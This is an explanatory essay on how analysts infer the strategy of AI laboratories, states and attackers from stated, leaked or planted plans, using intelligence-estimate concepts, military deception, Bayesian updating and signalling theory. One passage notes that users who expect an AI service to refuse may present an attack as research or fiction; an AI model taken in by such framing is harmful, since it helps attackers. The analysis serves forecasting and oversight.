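# Inferring the strategy of AI developers and attackers from their stated plans, including misleading ones

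## What is a stated plan, and what do analysts try to learn from it?

A stated plan is any record in which an actor says what it intends to do. Governments publish such records, employees leak them, armies seize them, and courts force companies to hand them over. Analysts read them to infer the strategy behind them and forecast what an AI developer, a state or an attacker will do. They take most of their vocabulary from military intelligence, where officers have worked on the same problem for far longer.

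In a hypothetical case, an AI laboratory's internal roadmap leaks. The laboratory writes that after next spring it will start no more very large training runs (the weeks or months of computation on many thousands of chips that produce its biggest models) and will use the chips to serve customers instead. A rival government with its own AI programme must decide whether to believe this. If the laboratory does stop, the government can spend less or take longer over safety testing without falling behind. But the government may lose a year if it relaxes and the laboratory keeps training. At first, its officials have little evidence beyond the text.

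### Strategy, capability and intention

The officials want to know the laboratory's strategy, and a roadmap is only part of one. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Strategy* (2018), a note for military planners, divides a strategy into ends (what the actor wants), ways (how it proposes to get it), means (the resources it has) and the risks it runs. Business writers define strategy similarly. War on the Rocks' *Strategy* quotes Alfred Chandler, who defined a firm's strategy as its long-term goals and the courses of action and resources it commits to them, and Michael Porter, who also combined a firm's ends with its means.

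On any of these definitions, "no more very large runs" is a way of pursuing an end. A laboratory might choose it because money is short, because its researchers expect more from smaller models, because its leaders fear what a larger model could do, or because they want to save up for one enormous run in two years. These reasons lead to very different conduct later, so even a government that believed the whole roadmap would still need to infer the laboratory's strategy.

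Capability is the easier thing to estimate. In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, a Cold War essay on how the CIA should write its estimates, Abbot E. Smith defines a capability as a course of action within an actor's power. He says the estimates should cover only capabilities that would affect American security. He separates gross capability, which ignores any opposition, from net capability, which allows for it. A laboratory with enough chips and electricity has the gross capability for a very large run. If its government could cut off the power, its net capability is smaller.

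None of this settles what the actor will do. Smith notes that Britain could certainly have conquered Iceland, but American estimators ignored the possibility because they knew of no British objective it would serve. He allows an estimator to set a capability aside if using it would not serve the actor's objectives, would go against the actor's political, moral or psychological compulsions, or would require too much sacrifice. These are all judgements about what the actor wants or can bring itself to do, and Smith has limited trust in them. He points out that few people would have predicted that Tito could turn against Stalin or that the United States could abandon isolationism. He thinks an estimator should reject many courses of action as improbable but should not rule any out as impossible.

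Knowing a laboratory's capabilities helps even less than usual in judging whether it will follow the roadmap. Any laboratory can stop, and one that stops but keeps its chips can start again, so a complete inventory of its data centres would be consistent with either stopping or continuing. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China’s Intentions*, an essay on reading Beijing's strategy from open sources, argues that capabilities "do not inexorably lead to behavior". Leaders decide whether to use them, taking into account domestic politics, provocations and the strength of others. The essay adds that actors also build things for reasons that have little to do with strategy. For example, the branches of the Chinese military have arguably taken on new missions partly to win money from one another. A laboratory's research teams may compete for chips in a similar way.

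American intelligence analysts found it much harder to assess Soviet intentions than Soviet capabilities. The CIA's *Prediction of Soviet Intentions* judged that assessments of military and economic capabilities had been "remarkably accurate" but that the treatment of political intentions had not been as good. For example, analysts were slow to see the importance of the Soviet "peace program" of the late 1960s, even after the leadership had openly adopted it and a Party Congress had formally approved it.

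An intention is something the actor has decided to do, unlike a capability or a wish. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, studied how ordinary people distinguish wishing from intending. People use verbs of intention almost entirely for the actor's own actions. In a sample of press usage, what followed *intend*, *plan* and *decide* referred to the agent in 98 per cent of cases, compared with 63 per cent for *want*, *wish* and *hope*. People also treat an intention as the conclusion of reasoning. Students had to supply the missing verb in a sentence about a man and a large charity donation. When the donation followed from a reason already given, 97 per cent chose a verb of intention. When the sentence went on to say that the man knew little about charities, so that he seemed to be still deliberating, 43 per cent did.

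By that standard, "we will start no more large runs after spring, because each one costs more than it earns" reads like an intention, and "we hope to rely less on scale" does not. But Malle and Knobe were studying how people interpret one another, and the verbs in an organisation's plan can be misleading. A junior planner can write "we will" about something no director has seen, so the test for an organisation has to be whether someone with the authority to make the decision has made it.

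Intentions can also be conditional. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, sorts the intentions that observers attribute to an adversary into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo. An opportunistic state may have plans ready for gaining ground but not act on them while the likely losses look high. Similarly, an AI laboratory could plan no large training runs unless a competitor pulls ahead, and its staff might leave that condition out of the roadmap because every colleague already knows it. For reasons like these, a forecast of intention can seldom be a simple yes or no. The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* describes the end product as a set of enemy capabilities and, where the information allows, the relative probability that the enemy will adopt each one.

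### Who chose the audience

People write plans differently for different readers. How a plan reached the analyst is a clue to its intended readers, and so to what its author put in and left out.

Whoever publishes a plan chooses its audience, and usually chooses several at once. The Asan Forum describes Chinese Communist Party documents that set priorities for officials, advertise the party's achievements to citizens and raise the standing of the leader. A phrase about the resolve to defeat Taiwanese independence may be meant both to deter people in Taipei and to please nationalists at home. Text written for so many readers tends to be vague. In 2017 the party set a goal of "world-class forces" by mid-century, and the Asan Forum says it is unclear whether even senior officials know what the phrase requires. Stated plans can also be insincere. Yarhi-Milo explains that an actor with malign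 plans could make a reassuring statement as easily as one with benign plans if lying carries no penalty, which is why theorists give more weight to "costly signals", those that would leave an insincere sender worse off. Published plans still have some credibility because officials and employees take instructions from them, so publishing a false plan risks misdirecting the publisher's own people.

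A captured plan is one that reached the analyst without its author's apparent consent, such as a paper that soldiers found in a command post or a spy copied. A captured attack plan is usually written for the people who would carry it out, so it contains many details about timings, routes and equipment but little about the purpose. It may contain nothing about whether a commander has approved the operation, which was the difficulty with the Hamas plan that Israel held in 2022.

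A leak is a capture with an insider's help, and it involves two choices of audience. The laboratory's planners wrote for colleagues, so they could be franker about money and failed projects than they would be in a press release. They may also have been lobbying those colleagues. A team that wants the chips for its own product, for example, has good reason to describe the end of large training runs as settled. The leaker then chose the outside audience, and perhaps which pages to release. Someone who wanted to embarrass the leadership might hold back an appendix of exceptions. If the laboratory arranged the leak itself, it also chose the outside audience, and the roadmap is really a published plan. The word "apparent" in the definition of a captured plan allows for this possibility.

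When a court or regulator compels disclosure, it matters whether the document already existed. Old emails and board minutes were written for colleagues, but the opposing side's lawyers may have picked the most damaging ones to quote, and the documents are often years out of date by the time outsiders read them. When a company writes new answers for a regulator, the regulator chooses the question and company lawyers choose the words. Because a false answer can bring a penalty, the answer is likely to be narrow but accurate as far as it goes. A laboratory might truthfully tell a regulator that it has "no current plans" for a large training run and approve one a month later.

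The provider of an AI service can sometimes see a plan forming in a user's requests. Because users want help from the service, they tend to write about the next task (translate this, fix that piece of code) and not the aim it serves. They have little reason to boast, but if they expect the service to refuse, they have a reason to lie about their purpose and may present an attack as research or fiction. The provider sees only the part of the work that they bring to it. Many such logs are not stated plans, since the users never write down what they mean to do, and the analyst has to reconstruct the plan from the tasks. If the provider later publishes an account of the case, it selects again from what it saw, with its own reputation in mind.

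### Four explanations of the same document

Whatever its route, an analyst can explain a stated plan in four ways. For the roadmap they come out like this:

- It is an adopted plan, one that somebody with authority has decided to carry out. The laboratory's leaders have made up their minds, and the last large run ends in spring.
- It is an unadopted plan: a genuine draft, wish or sales pitch that nobody has decided to carry out. A planning team wrote the roadmap as one option among several, and the directors have not chosen.
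- It is a planted plan, which somebody made or released so that an opponent would believe something false about the author's strategy. The laboratory wants the rival government to relax while it goes on training.
- It is an adopted plan that will later change. The leaders mean it today, and in the autumn a competitor releases a better model and they reverse themselves.

Any of these four situations could produce the same pages, and authenticating the roadmap would not rule any of them out. Forensic work might prove that laboratory staff wrote it on the date it bears, which would exclude an outside forger. But the laboratory could still have planted a real document, for instance by leaking a draft that its directors rejected last year.

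Parts of the same document can also fall under different headings. The Asan Forum suggests that Chinese ministries take the party's general guidance and work out plans within their own constraints, and that more precise goals have probably not yet been set for dates beyond the current five-year cycle. For those dates, the leadership has adopted a goal, but the plan for reaching it may not exist. In the roadmap, next quarter's chip allocation might be firm, while the end of large runs might be a hope.

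Analysts can easily mistake a later change of plan for a lie. The Asan Forum observes that hardly anyone in 1975 could have predicted China's goals for 1985, because Deng Xiaoping's turn to "reform and opening" came in between. Smith warns that a nation's objectives may shift with or without a change of government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the same of their own side and tell planners to keep reassessing a strategy for as long as it runs. So a laboratory that resumes large training runs after a year has not shown that its roadmap was false when its staff wrote it. A government that cut its budget because of a sincere roadmap may still be harmed when the plan changes. It should have kept checking whether the plan still held, because a search for deception would have found nothing.

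How much weight each explanation deserves is a question for Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in.

### Two kinds of deception

Planted plans need separate treatment because the people who plant them anticipate the analyst's reasoning. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015), a paper on using computers to anticipate an enemy, lists recognizing an opponent's plan and discovering deception as separate tasks, because a capable opponent will probably both hide its real plan and leave false clues.

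*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) defines deception as the deliberate misrepresentation of reality to gain a competitive advantage. Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig's essay in the book treats secrecy as the core of deception, since every deceiver has some truth to protect. But the deceiver also wants the target to believe something and to act on that belief in a way that benefits the deceiver. Lying is therefore not enough, because the target may not believe the lie. By this measure, a planted roadmap has failed if it convinces every official in the rival government but doesn't change what the government does.

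Daniel and Herbig distinguish two variants. Ambiguity-increasing deception, their "A-type", gives the target more possibilities to take seriously. The false possibilities must be plausible and threaten enough harm that the target cannot ignore them. The target then either waits for better information, which gives the deceiver time, or spreads its resources thinly to cover everything. In the Second World War, the Allies used Plan Bodyguard to threaten invasions of Scandinavia, several parts of France and the Mediterranean, which helped keep German forces in Norway and the Balkans when Germany needed them in France. A deceiver can also create ambiguity about timing. Before landing in Sicily in 1943, the British twice pretended to postpone invasions that they never meant to launch.

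Misleading deception, or "M-type", reduces ambiguity by making one wrong possibility attractive, so that the target prepares for it and is weak everywhere else. Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, it passed off its build-up on the border as an exercise connected with an invasion of Britain, and it exploited Stalin's belief that an ultimatum would come first. The deception left Stalin, in Barton Whaley's words, "quite certain, very decisive, and wrong".

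Daniel and Herbig think that strategic deceivers mostly try to mislead their opponents rather than confuse them, because misleading them gains more. They also think deceivers seldom fully succeed, because prudent commanders keep something back for other contingencies. They suggest placing results on a scale from complete misdirection to complete confusion. They put the pretence that the main Allied landing in France would come at Calais about three-quarters of the way towards misdirection just before D-Day, because most German generals expected Calais but kept guarding other stretches of coast. When an attempt to mislead fails to convince, it tends to shift towards confusion, which can still benefit the deceiver.

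A laboratory could use the roadmap either to mislead or to confuse. To mislead, it would leak one clear document and arrange for other signs to agree with it, for example by cancelling a few job advertisements. The government would be more inclined to believe the document because it would be relieved to have a consistent picture at last. To confuse, the laboratory could leak several incompatible roadmaps, such as one with plans to stop, one with plans to double its effort and one with plans to move abroad. The second method takes less effort and is probably harder to recognise, because a large organisation that is arguing about its future produces contradictory drafts anyway, and some of them leak without anyone intending to deceive.

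## How much should a stated plan change an analyst's estimate?

A stated plan should change an estimate only to the extent that the analyst was more likely to see it under one explanation than under another. For example, if a laboratory would have let the same roadmap leak whether or not its directors had adopted it, a rival government can't learn from the leak whether they adopted it, however detailed the roadmap is.

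### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns this comparison into arithmetic. The analyst first gives each explanation a probability without considering the new evidence. This is the prior. The analyst then supposes that each explanation is true in turn and estimates how probable the evidence would be in that case. Multiplying the two figures for each explanation, and rescaling the products so that they add up to one, gives the revised probabilities, or posteriors. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

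Pr(H | E) = Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) ÷ Pr(E)

The vertical bar means "given", and Pr(E) is the total of Pr(E | H) × Pr(H) across all the hypotheses.

Odds are more convenient when there are only two hypotheses. Jack Zlotnick, who had worked on the method as a CIA analyst, gave the rule as R = P × L in his 1970 paper *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. P is the odds before the evidence, R is the odds after it, and L is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. In his example, foreign troops deploy to a border, and an analyst thinks this is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. L is then 2/1, so the odds of imminent war double. If L is 1/1, the odds do not change.

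The CIA began testing the rule on past crises in 1967. That year, Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967) proposed it to the US Navy as a model for military analysts in *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*. In the CIA's version, analysts judged only L for each item of evidence, and a computer did the multiplying. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes University of Michigan experiments that gave some reason for this division of labour. People read a series of events and gave a likelihood ratio for each. When their ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, their overall estimate was typically about 2 to 1.

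Zlotnick's most useful advice for anyone reading stated plans is about propaganda. Analysts normally rate a source's reliability, but he thinks they can skip this for propaganda if they consider why somebody made the statement rather than whether it is true. In the summer of 1962, for example, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. An analyst could estimate how likely the assurances were if missiles were on the way and how likely if they were not, which is quicker than deciding whether to believe them. A government that was hiding missiles had at least as much reason to give these assurances as one that was not, so they should hardly have changed the analyst's estimate.

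### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an informant gives a security service a document in which an armed group sets out an attack on the power supply of a data centre where a company trains AI models. The service considers three explanations and assigns a prior of 0.3 to "adopted", 0.5 to "unadopted" and 0.2 to "planted".

The service then estimates how likely it was to obtain the document through this informant in each case. The group would guard a plan it meant to carry out, so the service puts the chance at 0.1. Drafts circulate more loosely, so it puts the chance at 0.2 for a plan the group never adopted. If the group planted the document, it wanted the service to find the plan, so the chance is 0.6. These figures need not add up to one, because each assumes a different explanation.

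The products are 0.03, 0.10 and 0.12, which total 0.25. Dividing each by 0.25 gives posteriors of 0.12, 0.40 and 0.48. Capturing the plan has therefore lowered the analyst's estimate that it is the adopted one.

This looks odd, but the calculation covers only what kind of document the service is holding. If the service had never thought of the data centre as a target, it might still worry more about an attack than it did the day before.

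Next, a surveillance drone films members of the group practising on a mock-up of an electrical substation, using the same number of teams and order of steps as the document. The service thinks it would see this with probability 0.6 if the group had adopted the plan, 0.05 if nobody had decided on it, and 0.1 if the group had planted it. The posteriors from the first step now serve as priors.

| | Prior | Chance of this capture | After the capture | Chance of this rehearsal | After the rehearsal |
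|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Unadopted | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Planted | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

The probability of "adopted" rises to about 0.51, with all of the gain coming from "unadopted". The odds of "adopted" against "planted" are still 3 to 2, because the capture was six times likelier if the group had planted the document and the rehearsal was six times likelier if it had adopted the plan. The service can be fairly sure that the group is doing something deliberate, but it is no better at telling an attack from a trick than it was before it had any evidence.

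### Two reports from one channel

Suppose that before the rehearsal the same informant had also supplied a list of equipment that agreed with the plan. The posteriors should have stayed at 0.12, 0.40 and 0.48, because once the plan had arrived, the list was about equally likely to follow under all three explanations. The figures 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 measure how easily papers reach the service through this informant, and the service had already allowed for that. Multiplying by them again would have wrongly raised "planted" from 0.48 to 0.76 and lowered "adopted" from 0.12 to 0.03.

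Double counting can just as easily make an analyst too trusting. Say an analyst hasn't considered that reports might be planted, and thinks each report of the plan is three times as likely if the group has adopted it than if it hasn't. Starting from a probability of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7, one report raises the odds to 9 to 7, a probability of 0.56. A second raises them to 27 to 7, or 0.79. But if one officer in the group controls the channel and wrote both reports, the second adds nothing and the estimate should stay at 0.56. Otherwise the officer could make the analyst as certain as they liked by sending more reports.

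The CIA's rule in 1967 was to count events rather than reports of them. For instance, Zlotnick treats a run of broadcasts on one propaganda theme as a single item, and likewise a series of photographs of one missile site under construction.

Without a rule, people are bad at judging how much a statement should change their estimate. In the experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* (*Psychological Science*), participants were as confident in a conclusion when all the agreement came from one primary source as when it came from several independent ones. Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, added the possibility of deceit. They told 180 people that a suspect had a 10 per cent chance of being a mob's hitman and that two police inspectors, each right 95 per cent of the time, would report on him. There was also a 10 per cent chance that both inspectors worked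 for the mob, in which case they knew the truth and always lied.

If the inspectors were certainly honest and both named the suspect, the probability of his guilt would rise from 10 to about 98 per cent. Allowing for the small chance that they share a paymaster, it rises only to about 47 per cent, and the probability that they are corrupt rises to about 52 per cent. Participants did not raise their suspicion of the inspectors enough in this case. When both inspectors cleared the suspect, which was unsurprising, participants became more suspicious of the inspectors when they should have become less so. When the inspectors contradicted each other, they could not both have been all-knowing liars, yet participants put the chance of corruption at 25 per cent on average. Their reasoning improved when they heard from a forensic expert and an eyewitness who had no connection with the inspectors.

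Evidence can also be dependent without any deception. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour for months and then moves troops to the border. By then, the only believable alternative to an invasion is that the large country will apply every pressure short of invading. Troop movements are nearly as likely under that alternative as under an invasion, so L is close to 1/1 just when the evidence looks most alarming. He thinks this is one reason why signs that seem obvious in hindsight did not persuade analysts at the time.

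### Guessed inputs and chosen evidence

The main objection to this method is that its inputs are guesses. Nobody has counted how often armed groups let informants leave with their real plans, and a posterior of 0.51 looks far more precise than the opinions it is based on. A clever opponent makes the estimate even less reliable by choosing which evidence the analyst sees.

Zlotnick concedes the first half, saying that likelihood ratios only roughly suggest how an analyst is weighing the evidence. He recommends several passes with different figures to see how much the conclusion depends on them. In the example, raising the prior for "planted" from 0.1 to 0.3, at the expense of "unadopted", lowers the final figure for "adopted" from 0.60 to 0.45. Raising the chance of capturing a planted document from 0.3 to 0.9 has much the same effect. The chance that a group that had planted the document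 would also be seen rehearsing matters more. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.3 lowers the final figure for "adopted" from 0.71 to 0.31, and above 0.15 "planted" becomes more likely than "adopted". So the service should concentrate on finding out whether this group would stage a rehearsal, and can leave the other estimates rough.

Analysts are also most inclined to forget that input. Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, a study of how to detect military deception, argue that people go straight from the evidence to the hypothesis that usually explains it, without considering how often the evidence turns up when the hypothesis is false. In their example, krypton gas is a by-product of uranium enrichment, so an agency that detects it in a Middle Eastern country infers a nuclear weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, and a government might release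 some on purpose as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours. Stech and Elsässer's remedy is to make analysts estimate how likely each item of evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and to include deception among the hypotheses from the start.

An analyst can also model the opponent's choice. The service might have reached its figure of 0.1 for a staged rehearsal by multiplying a 0.25 chance that the group knows about the drones by a 0.4 chance that it would stage something if it did. If the service later learns that the group has spotted the drones, the chance of a staged rehearsal becomes 0.4. The probability of "adopted" then falls to about 0.25, and that of "planted" rises to 0.68. The probability of "adopted" should probably fall further, since a group with a real plan would have practised indoors if it knew a drone was overhead. An opponent may also anticipate this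 reasoning, which is why game theorists model strategic deceivers.

These replies seem good enough to justify using the method, though they do not make the guesses any better. Little evidence shows that the method improves forecasts. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a brief lesson and found that their probabilities became more consistent with Bayes' rule, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong. Zlotnick admitted that a fair trial would need many real surprises, which nobody can pick out in advance.

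He also noticed that evidence loses value with age because plans change, so the service would have to revisit its figures for the document even if no new evidence arrived.

### Base rates as priors

Zlotnick says practical-minded analysts long for evidence whose weight they could look up in actuarial statistics. The nearest thing available is the base rate at which actors of a given kind have followed through on statements of a given kind, and it belongs in the prior.

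The CIA's Cuban test shows how much depends on this starting figure. Zlotnick reports that the testers began with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had never sent such missiles to any foreign country, and aerial photographs had failed to confirm more than 200 reports of missiles on the island. The evidence from 1962 moved the odds to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even by the end of the first week of October. It had multiplied the odds of a shipment by ten. If the testers had taken the lack of precedent to mean 100 to 1 against, the same evidence would have left them at 10 to 1 against, days before photographs confirmed the missiles. The CIA ran the test in 1967, when everyone knew the answer, so it is better evidence of how the arithmetic works than of what the method would have achieved in 1962.

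Political scientists have carefully measured one base rate, how often parties keep their election pledges. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. A manuscript version (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) gives detailed counts for 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns. The researchers counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether the promised action or outcome had happened, so they excluded promises such as respecting families. They then searched laws, decrees and budgets for evidence that the pledges had been fulfilled. When seven of the researchers independently judged the fulfilment of the same 40 pledges, pairs of judges agreed 93 per cent of the time. Agreement was lower, averaging 74 per cent, on which statements in a Canadian manifesto were pledges.

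Thomson and colleagues found that parties that went on to govern fulfilled 59 per cent of their pledges at least partly (5,044 of 8,547). For British governing parties, the figure was 86 per cent. The odds of fulfilment were about a third as high for parties in a majority coalition as for a party governing alone with a majority. Parties kept 89 per cent of their promises to leave something unchanged. Without those promises, the overall figure drops to 56 per cent.

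Forecasters need the rate for losing parties just as much. In Germany, governments at least partly carried out 45 per cent of the opposition's pledges, presumably because many were uncontroversial or because a governing party had promised the same thing. Since much of what parties promise would happen anyway, an analyst can't attribute a fulfilled pledge entirely to the promise.

Whether a plan has been adopted matters here too. According to a research poster from the Austrian Parliament, an average of 51 per cent of governing parties' pledges get at least partly into the coalition agreement, which sets out what the partners will do. In Germany, Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018) found that the parties at least partly kept almost 80 per cent of the 188 promises in their 2013 agreement. Even adopted plans can fail, and the estimate in the attack example should allow for this. If four in five adopted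 plans go ahead, a 0.51 chance that the group has adopted this plan means about a 0.41 chance that it will carry the plan out.

The rate at which promises are kept also depends on how they are counted. In The Week's *Do politicians keep their promises* (2019), political scientist Fraser McMillan describes a study of the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto in which the fulfilment rate was 69 per cent, or 48 per cent after weighting pledges by their importance to voters. The government gave parents access to maps of school buildings but missed its target for cutting migration. A volunteer project that included vaguer statements counted 29 per cent as fulfilled and 55 per cent as in progress. A rival government would care most about a laboratory's biggest promises, so the weighted figure is probably the better guide to how far it should trust them.

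The 59 per cent is a poor prior for companies because they can often drop a target without anyone noticing, whereas parties make their pledges in public, where opponents and journalists have good reason to track them. Lu (2025) and two co-authors examined 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting carbon emissions ended in 2020. They found that 88 firms had failed, only three of which received media coverage, and that the targets of another 320 had disappeared. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the researchers counted the remaining firms as having achieved their targets. Those firms make up 88 per cent of the firms that reported a result but only 61 per cent of all 1,041. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* adds that the researchers checked 117 of the vanished targets and found that the firms would have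 missed 63 per cent of them. AI companies' own record on their commitments is a closer match for an AI laboratory, but it is much shorter.

Base rates are even harder to establish for attackers. Their plans aren't promises to the people who capture them, they have good reason to hide the real ones, and nobody keeps a full list of the plans that came to nothing. A security service may only be able to narrow its prior to a wide range. If it had started with a probability of 0.1 for "adopted" and added the difference to "unadopted", the same document and the same rehearsal would have raised the probability of "adopted" to 0.24. Starting at 0.5, they would have raised it to 0.67.

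## What makes a statement of intent credible?

A statement is credible to the extent that its author would have been less likely to make it if it were false. This can be because the author has little reason to mislead the listener, or because a false statement would harm the author more than it helped. Economists and political scientists have analyzed both cases, and lawmakers have begun to penalize some false statements by AI developers.

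### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that its author can make, and later go back on, without losing anything. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives two easy cases. If a firm asks job applicants whether they are good employees, all will say yes, so the firm learns nothing. If two people want exactly the same outcome, they can tell each other what they know. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models the cases in between, where a better-informed sender and a receiver want somewhat different things.

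Suppose the laboratory with the leaked roadmap has decided how far to cut back its large training runs, on a scale from 0 (no cut) to 1 (a complete stop). The rival government thinks every value equally likely, and will slow its own programme by as much as it believes the laboratory is cutting back. The laboratory wants the government to slow down by a small amount b more than that cut, and both sides know b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the government's actual slowdown and the slowdown that side wants.

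When b is 0.1, the laboratory can't credibly give an exact figure. If the government believed exact figures, a laboratory whose true figure was 0.5 would report 0.6. The government would learn to subtract 0.1, the laboratory would start adding 0.2, and soon the government could learn nothing from the reported figures.

A rougher statement can survive. Let the laboratory say only "below a" or "above a". The government then acts on the middle of the range it has heard, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. For the laboratory to be honest on both sides of the line, it must be indifferent between the two messages when its true value is exactly a. It would then want the government to act on a + b, so a + b has to lie halfway between the two actions:

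a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] = (2a + 1)/4

which gives a = ½ − 2b

When b is 0.1, a is 0.3. The government acts on 0.15 if it hears "below 0.3" and on 0.65 if it hears "above 0.3". A laboratory at 0.25 wants the government to act on 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. A laboratory at 0.35 wants the government to act on 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it also tells the truth.

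Only a line at 0.3 is stable. If the two sides tried 0.5, the actions would be 0.25 and 0.75, and every laboratory above 0.4 would claim to be above 0.5. Once the government treated 0.4 as the line, laboratories above 0.35 would claim to be above that, then those above 0.325, and so on until the line settled at 0.3.

At b = 0.25 the formula puts the line at zero, so there is no "below" message and the government stays at 0.5 whatever it hears. When interests are closer, more categories are possible. At b = 0.05 there are three, with lines at about 0.13 and 0.47. The ranges get wider towards the top, and the laboratory would like to exaggerate upwards, so its most reassuring messages are also its least precise.

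Even the two-way message reduces the government's average squared error from about 0.083 to 0.031. Vague wording in a published plan may therefore be as precise as its author could credibly have been. But the model gives only an upper limit on how much the laboratory's statements can convey. If the government ignores everything the laboratory says, the laboratory has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the government is then right to ignore them.

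The weakest assumption is that the government knows b. If it thinks b is 0.1 when b is really 0.3, every laboratory between 0.1 and 0.3 will falsely claim to be above the line, and the government will believe it. So an analyst reading cheap talk needs to estimate how far the author's interests differ from the reader's, and the text itself is a poor source for that estimate.

A sender who visibly destroys some of its own money can convey more than one who only talks. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) continues work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks on this effect.

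### Costly signals

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their stated intentions credible. They can tie their hands by making a commitment that would be damaging to break, typically because voters would punish a retreat, or sink costs by paying at the outset, for example to mobilise troops. Our laboratory could tie its hands by publicly promising its investors that large runs will end, or sink costs by paying a penalty to cancel a chip order.

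A penalty for breaking a promise can make the promise credible. Suppose a laboratory secretly plans to continue training and would gain 10 if a government believed its promise to stop. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 4, the laboratory makes it anyway and gains 6 overall. If the penalty is 12, the laboratory doesn't make the promise, so a government that hears such a promise can believe it. A sincere laboratory incurs no penalty in either case because it keeps its word. But deterrence also depends on how likely the laboratory thinks it is to be penalized. If the chance of discovery is one in three, a penalty of 12 amounts to an expected loss of only 4.

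Sincere and insincere laboratories both have to pay a sunk cost. If being believed is worth 10 to each, any payment large enough to deter the insincere laboratory also deters the sincere one. A sunk cost separates them only if the sincere laboratory gains more from being believed or finds the payment easier. The size of a sacrifice is therefore a poor measure of how much it proves, and an analyst also has to ask how hard the same sacrifice would have been for an insincere laboratory.

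In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war because they cannot back down if the opponent refuses to. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way to make US threats to defend distant interests believable. An AI laboratory that binds itself to stop training faces a similar danger, since it could not resume if a competitor pulled ahead. Most laboratories will want a way out, as Anthropic did when it changed its pledge to pause, so it makes sense to check a promise for one before giving it much weight.

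Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a report for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. They list four mechanisms, which differ mainly in when the sender pays:

- Tying hands, where the sender pays for going back on a commitment. A developer might publicly commit to testing its models.
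- Sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start, such as building a large testing facility.
- Installment costs, which fall due in the future. A company could accept tools that account for how it uses the chips in its data centres, and would bear the burden for as long as the tools ran.
- Reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can win back. A developer might invest in a model whose workings people can interpret, and later sell it to customers who value that.

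Reducible costs seem to be the weakest evidence of good intentions of the four, because a company that cared only about sales might make the same investment. Installment costs have an advantage for observers who worry that a company will change its plans, because they get a new warning if it stops paying. A testing facility gives no such warning, since it remains standing even if the company changes its plans.

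One of the report's case studies covers signals from the major powers about military AI and autonomous weapons. Official positions in this field differ widely in how much a government gives up by stating them. In 2018 Chinese diplomats at United Nations talks in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they defined these so narrowly, as weapons that nobody could switch off and that evolved on their own, that few armies would want one. China therefore gave up almost nothing by supporting the ban. The US Department of Defense reissued its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before fielding, which slows each programme. But the department can waive the review in an emergency, and outsiders rarely see a review take place. CSET warns that officials may misread signals if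 they lack the context to assess capabilities in a particular technology. This is a particular problem with autonomy, because much of it is software.

The case study on language models compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the lost business as an installment cost and thought it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more believable. OpenAI had published a long account of the risks of GPT-4, but they judged that the release of ChatGPT four months earlier, which seemed to set off a rush among competitors, had overshadowed this signal. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so publishing this assessment was itself costly for her.

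Their reading of the delay is plausible, but a company might also hold a product back because it is short of computing power or the product isn't ready, and the delay would look much the same from outside. The evidence is better when outsiders can see what the company gave up. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland research centre CPPPE, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Selected partners got access to prepare their defences. Readers could at least tell from the document that a finished and capable model existed. However, the document also advertised Anthropic's technical lead, which offset some of what the company gave up by withholding the model.

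CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A laboratory might cancel a chip order to save cash without realising that a foreign ministry is reading this as a signal.

### How law changes the price

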